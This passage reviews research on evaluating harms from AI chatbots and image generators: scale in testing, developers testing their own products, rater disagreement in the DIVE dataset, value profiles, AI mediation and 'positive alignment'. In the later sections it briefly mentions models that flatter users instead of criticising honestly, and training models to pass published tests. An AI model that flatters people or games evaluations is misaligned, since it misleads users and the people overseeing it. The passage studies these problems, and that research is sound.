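But the experiment compared two deliberately different versions of one model, so it can't show whether people would notice the smaller differences between the four models. It also measured only participants' impressions and didn't test for harm, such as whether those who found the chatbot more human then followed bad advice or became dependent on it.

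### More tests, more users, more kinds of people

Measuring harm "at scale" can mean three different things in this research, and progress on one may not help with the others. The evidence for each sense comes from work that Rieser published with colleagues.

Ibrahim and colleagues increased the number of tests by using simulated users and automated judges, which let a developer repeat thousands of conversations whenever a model changes. But one language model played every user in the main experiment, and all the conversations were in English. Repeating the experiment would produce more data but add little variety among the users.

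The number of users matters in the 2023 framework because a harm too rare to show up in an experiment may still affect many people after release. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 ends in serious harm. A study of 1,101 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including a case, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 100 cases daily. Weidinger and colleagues therefore wanted monitoring after release as well as experiments before it.

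STAR increased the variety of people who design and judge the tests. Rieser's VOICES team is also concerned with increasing this variety. Each added category multiplies the number of conversations needed. If researchers want 100 conversations for each combination of three genders and five ethnic groups, they need 1,500. Adding four age bands raises the total to 6,000. STAR used only gender and race, partly because more complex instructions would have overburdened the red teamers.

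### Testing an employer's products

Rieser and many of her co-authors work for a company that develops some of the systems they evaluate. This could give them reasons to choose convenient tests or leave embarrassing results unpublished. Outsiders can't reproduce the STAR results exactly because the researchers tested an unnamed proprietary model. The anthropomorphism study tested a Google model, used another copy to play the user, and used a third Google model as one of the three judges.

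Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against bias by choosing judges from three companies, repeating part of the study with other models as the user, and publishing their code and test set so that others could check the work. They did not report that Google's model was safer than its competitors.

Wider evidence gives the objection some support. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' and third parties' reports on social impacts from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, since the sample included third-party studies because they had evaluated something, while a developer's release report could score zero on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is, not the quality of the tests.

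Google had the highest average score of the 16 developers sampled, at 1.30, but its reporting had declined across releases. In anonymous interviews for the same study, one person at a for-profit developer said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That comment is evidence about the industry's incentives, and neither the interviews nor the scores concern Rieser's own conduct.

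The best reply to the objection is that outsiders lack access. Only a developer can reliably report where its training data came from, how much computing it used or whom it paid to moderate content. It can also test a model before release and change it if the results are bad. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues accordingly gave developers the main responsibility for capability tests, while also calling for independent evaluations. They thought governments and other third parties were often better placed to study effects on society. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) makes a similar case for dedicated evaluation institutions, drawing on safety testing in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals.

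Publishing the methods is a weaker reply than it seems, because it lets outsiders check a test but also lets developers train their models to pass it. Weidinger and colleagues warned about this themselves and recommended that independent evaluators keep some tests secret from developers, which researchers can't do when they work for the developer.

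## Whose judgement counts as correct

Rieser called her keynote at the 2025 ACL conference "Whose Gold?". The title refers to the gold standard, the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. In 2017 she and her colleagues had used human ratings as the reference for judging automatic metrics, but by 2025 she was questioning that reference. In the ACL abstract, she asks what follows if human feedback reflects contradictory values, with conflicts "not just between individuals, but also within them". Rieser gave the talk again at Heriot-Watt that October.

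Ratings can show what particular people thought of an output when asked a particular question, but not whose view a developer should follow when those people disagree. A developer who takes a majority vote is also choosing whose view to follow, but may not realise it.

### Error, ambiguity and real disagreement

Suppose one rater calls an image safe and another calls it unsafe. One of them may have clicked without looking, in which case the developer should discard that label as rater error. Or the question may be ambiguous, so that one rater judged whether the image upset her and the other judged whether it might upset anyone, and better instructions would help. But both raters may have looked carefully and understood the question in the same way, and still disagree because their values or experiences differ. Instructions can remove that disagreement only by telling one rater to give the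 other's answer.

An invented example shows what a majority vote can hide. Ten people rate an image, seven from group A and three from group B:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 |
| Group B | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The majority label, "safe", doesn't show that everyone in group B called the image unsafe. Publishing the vote count wouldn't help much, because another image could also get four "unsafe" votes, three from group A and one from group B, with no clear split between the groups.

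The developer could give each group equal weight instead of each person. The share of "unsafe" votes is 1/7 in group A and 3/3 in group B, which averages 57%, so the label changes to "unsafe" although no rater has changed their vote. But only three raters come from group B. If the group were evenly split, three members picked at random would still all say "unsafe" one time in eight, so the developer would have to ask more members to find out whether the group objects.

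### The DIVE dataset

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, did this for AI-generated images. Rieser was one of the thirteen authors. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. Of the images, 450 concern bias, 300 sexually explicit content and 250 violence. Participants in a public challenge had submitted all of them as unsafe. The team favoured images on which earlier raters had split most evenly, so DIVE is useful for studying disagreement but can't show how common disagreement is for ordinary images.

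The researchers recruited 30 groups of raters, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 637 raters and 31,980 ratings remained. The full dataset has 35,164 ratings, apparently because it includes ratings from the people who failed. Each rater saw about 50 images, and members of 20 to 30 groups rated each image. In STAR, researchers had matched some raters to the group that a conversation targeted.

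This design helps separate the reasons for disagreement. Attention checks caught careless raters, and raters who lacked the cultural knowledge to judge an image could answer "unsure". Raters scored harm twice on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also explain their scores in writing. *Just a strange pic* (2025) combines written comments from 637 annotators with their safety labels to examine how they reason and whether fixed safety categories capture everything they consider.

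Rastogi and colleagues compared the scores that different groups of raters gave. Each figure in the table is the probability that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than a rater from the second, and 0.5 means no difference. Gen Z raters were 18 to 27 years old and Gen X raters were 44 or over.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
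| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and the age difference is negligible. Knowing a rater's ethnicity or gender would barely help predict their score for a given image.

Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. The researchers simulated an ordinary safety test by drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set's scores. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images on which the two sets reached opposite verdicts in at least half the runs. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that other raters passed, roughly 5% to 6% of the bias images. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged.

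Rastogi and colleagues also compared their raters with people trained to apply a written safety policy, and with two automated classifiers. They report that all three often missed bias that the diverse raters had found, but these count as misses only if the diverse raters were right. To get one answer per image, the researchers took the higher of each rater's two scores and then the most common of these across raters, which can hide a minority view, as the vote of ten did. They had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained the gap.

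### What a score of three means

A five-point scale gives more detail than a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", but people may use the points differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, again including Rieser, developed two measures of how a group's scores relate to severity.

One measure checks whether each step up the scale reflects a difference in severity as trained raters understand it. If they consider 30% of the images that a group scored 2 to be unsafe, and also 30% of those it scored 3, the step from 2 to 3 reflects no such difference. The other measure checks how well a group separates safe images from unsafe ones. It is roughly the chance that the group scores an unsafe image higher than a safe one.

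Both measures need a reference for which images are unsafe, and the researchers tried two. When the reference came from trained raters who followed written guidelines, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the steps, though they separated safe from unsafe about as well as other groups. When it came from the rest of the crowd, Black groups did worst on both measures. The image ratings were the same both times, so a group can look like a poor judge of harm simply because the developer picked a reference that differs from its views.

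Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgement did. If so, replacing experts with a larger crowd would not automatically help minorities.

They warn developers not to use the measures to exclude groups, but recommend choosing the most responsive raters within each group when developers want to improve training that follows guidelines. This keeps every group in the data, but it favours the members who agree most with the guidelines and could remove the dissent the developer was trying to find. Cercas Curry and Rieser's 2019 filter for spammers had a similar side effect.

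### Describing people instead of groups

DIVE shows that groups are not uniform. Black Gen Z raters agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while for Black Gen X raters the ratio was 1.06. Agreement across all raters was also low, at 0.24 out of 1, so even a fairly cohesive group may contain a lot of disagreement. If a developer averages the judgements of Black raters, many of those raters would reject the result.

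*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by modelling individuals. Rieser is one of its nine authors. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. Another model then uses this description, called a value profile, to predict how the person will rate something new.

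One of their examples is the question of whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral. The model assigned a 92% probability to "moral" when given a profile that stresses individual liberty, and 94% to "immoral" when given one that puts the collective good first.

The researchers measured how much a description helps by comparing prediction errors with and without it:

information = error without the description − error with it

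In a hypothetical example, the error is 0.90 with no information about the rater, 0.70 with the person's past ratings and 0.75 with the profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the information in the ratings. In the experiments, the best profiles preserved over 70% on all four large datasets. Demographic details helped little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party politics was a strong predictor.

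This seems to conflict with DIVE, which calls demographics a crucial proxy for different viewpoints. The two results are compatible if demographic groups are used to reveal that a safety test systematically overlooks some people's objections, rather than to predict what one person thinks, which they do poorly. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2025) supports the point about individuals. It reports that demographic information alone cannot precisely describe someone's values, and that leading models of the time predicted people's value judgements with only 55% to 65% accuracy.

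A profile is a guess, because several sets of values could explain the same ratings. People may also not want a company to guess their values at all. Sorensen and colleagues propose letting people edit their profiles or write their own. They also point out that a person has one correct answer only to the extent that they are consistent. If someone rates the same joke differently on two days, a better profile may not resolve the conflict.

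### Paying for more raters and settling on one policy

Collecting enough ratings from every group is expensive. DIVE's raters received $22.50 each, so paying the 637 whose ratings the team analysed cost more than $14,000 for 1,000 images. A developer who wants to test every new model this way would have to pay raters each time.

Recruiting equal numbers of people for each combination of gender, age and ethnicity makes better use of the money, since each person's ratings count towards all three comparisons. Rastogi and colleagues also tried replacing people with a small language model. When they told it which group to represent, the correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. A larger model may do better, but researchers would need human ratings to find out. Mishra and colleagues accept that diverse feedback often costs more than ratings based on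 guidelines, but argue that multicultural alignment requires it.

Even with unlimited ratings, a company has to decide what its product does. An image generator can't both produce a picture and refuse to. The model could behave differently for different users or communities, but an image made for someone in one group can easily reach someone in another, and somebody still has to choose the default setting and the limits on what users may change.

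Developers can use diverse ratings to improve a single policy without replacing it. Mishra and colleagues suggest using the ratings to find where a group's views depart from the guidelines, then inspecting those images. In the invented example, the developer would look at the image and ask group B's raters what they had seen in it. The developer might still allow the image, but would know whom the decision affected.

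Another response to disagreement is to help people look for a position they can share. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which Rieser co-wrote, discusses a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each person would rank them and holds a simulated election. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

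In experiments with groups of up to five, participants endorsed the AI mediator's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. The initial statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but those revised after criticism gave minorities extra weight. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of fairness. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in an explicit voting rule that designers can inspect and change. They also warn that statements for much larger groups might become bland, and that nobody could easily check whether a statement faithfully summarised 1,000 opinions. They suggest starting with groups of ten and combining the results in stages, so that participants can inspect each one.

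### From safety to well-being

In "Whose Gold?", Rieser argued for going beyond "narrow safety and engagement metrics" to promote human well-being. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar argument at length. Rieser is one of its sixteen authors, who come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They state that the views are their own and not necessarily their employers'.

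They want to keep existing work on preventing harm, which they call negative alignment, but think it is too narrow as the only aim. A model can satisfy every safety rule and still be mediocre or flatter its users. Safety rules also contain value judgements that are easy to overlook. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb but help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, although many people object to factory farming. As AI systems act more independently, developers will find it harder to list every harm in advance.

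Their argument about preferences applies most directly to human feedback. People may prefer flattery to honest criticism, or a quick answer to understanding the subject, so a model trained on their preferences can work against their interests. A person's own values can conflict in this way. A student may want a finished essay tonight and also want to become a better writer, and a rating collected straight after the reply will probably reflect the first wish. Cercas Curry and Rieser had made a related complaint about customer satisfaction in their work on sexual harassment of chatbots.

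These are good reasons to think that harm avoidance leaves something out, but weaker evidence that developers can successfully aim at well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a positive aim might prevent problems such as flattery, but they support this mainly with an analogy to psychology, where programmes that build well-being have also reduced psychiatric symptoms.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

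A system that promotes someone's well-being has to act on some idea of what is good for her, and she may disagree with it. Laukkonen and colleagues take seriously the objection that this is paternalistic. They ask when a system may resist a user's stated wishes, and who has the standing to define a good life.

They argue that users should choose. A user could have an assistant that simply follows instructions, or authorise one to hold her to her long-term goals. They call the latter "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", where the developer decides. Communities could also adapt models to their own values. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They want many organisations to share oversight because they think any central attempt to define the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

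User choice works well for someone who asks an assistant to keep her off social media until she finishes work. It works less well when she changes her mind. If she asks on Monday for strict support in giving up gambling and on Friday for betting odds, both requests are her own, and the system has to favour one. Many people will also never change the settings, so whoever chose the default decides for them. The parent who buys the homeschooling package is choosing for a child. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that no approach to alignment is culturally neutral, and that many people will find any given approach less than ideal or even harmful.

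Developers would also need a valid measure of well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues say that current tests largely consist of single questions and answers. They call for long-term studies of whether an assistant helps people grow or makes them dependent. Because such data are hard to collect, they propose short-term signs, such as whether a user feels more competent or is learning to do a task without help. Developers could soon be training models to improve those signs, long before anyone knows whether they predict long-term well-being.
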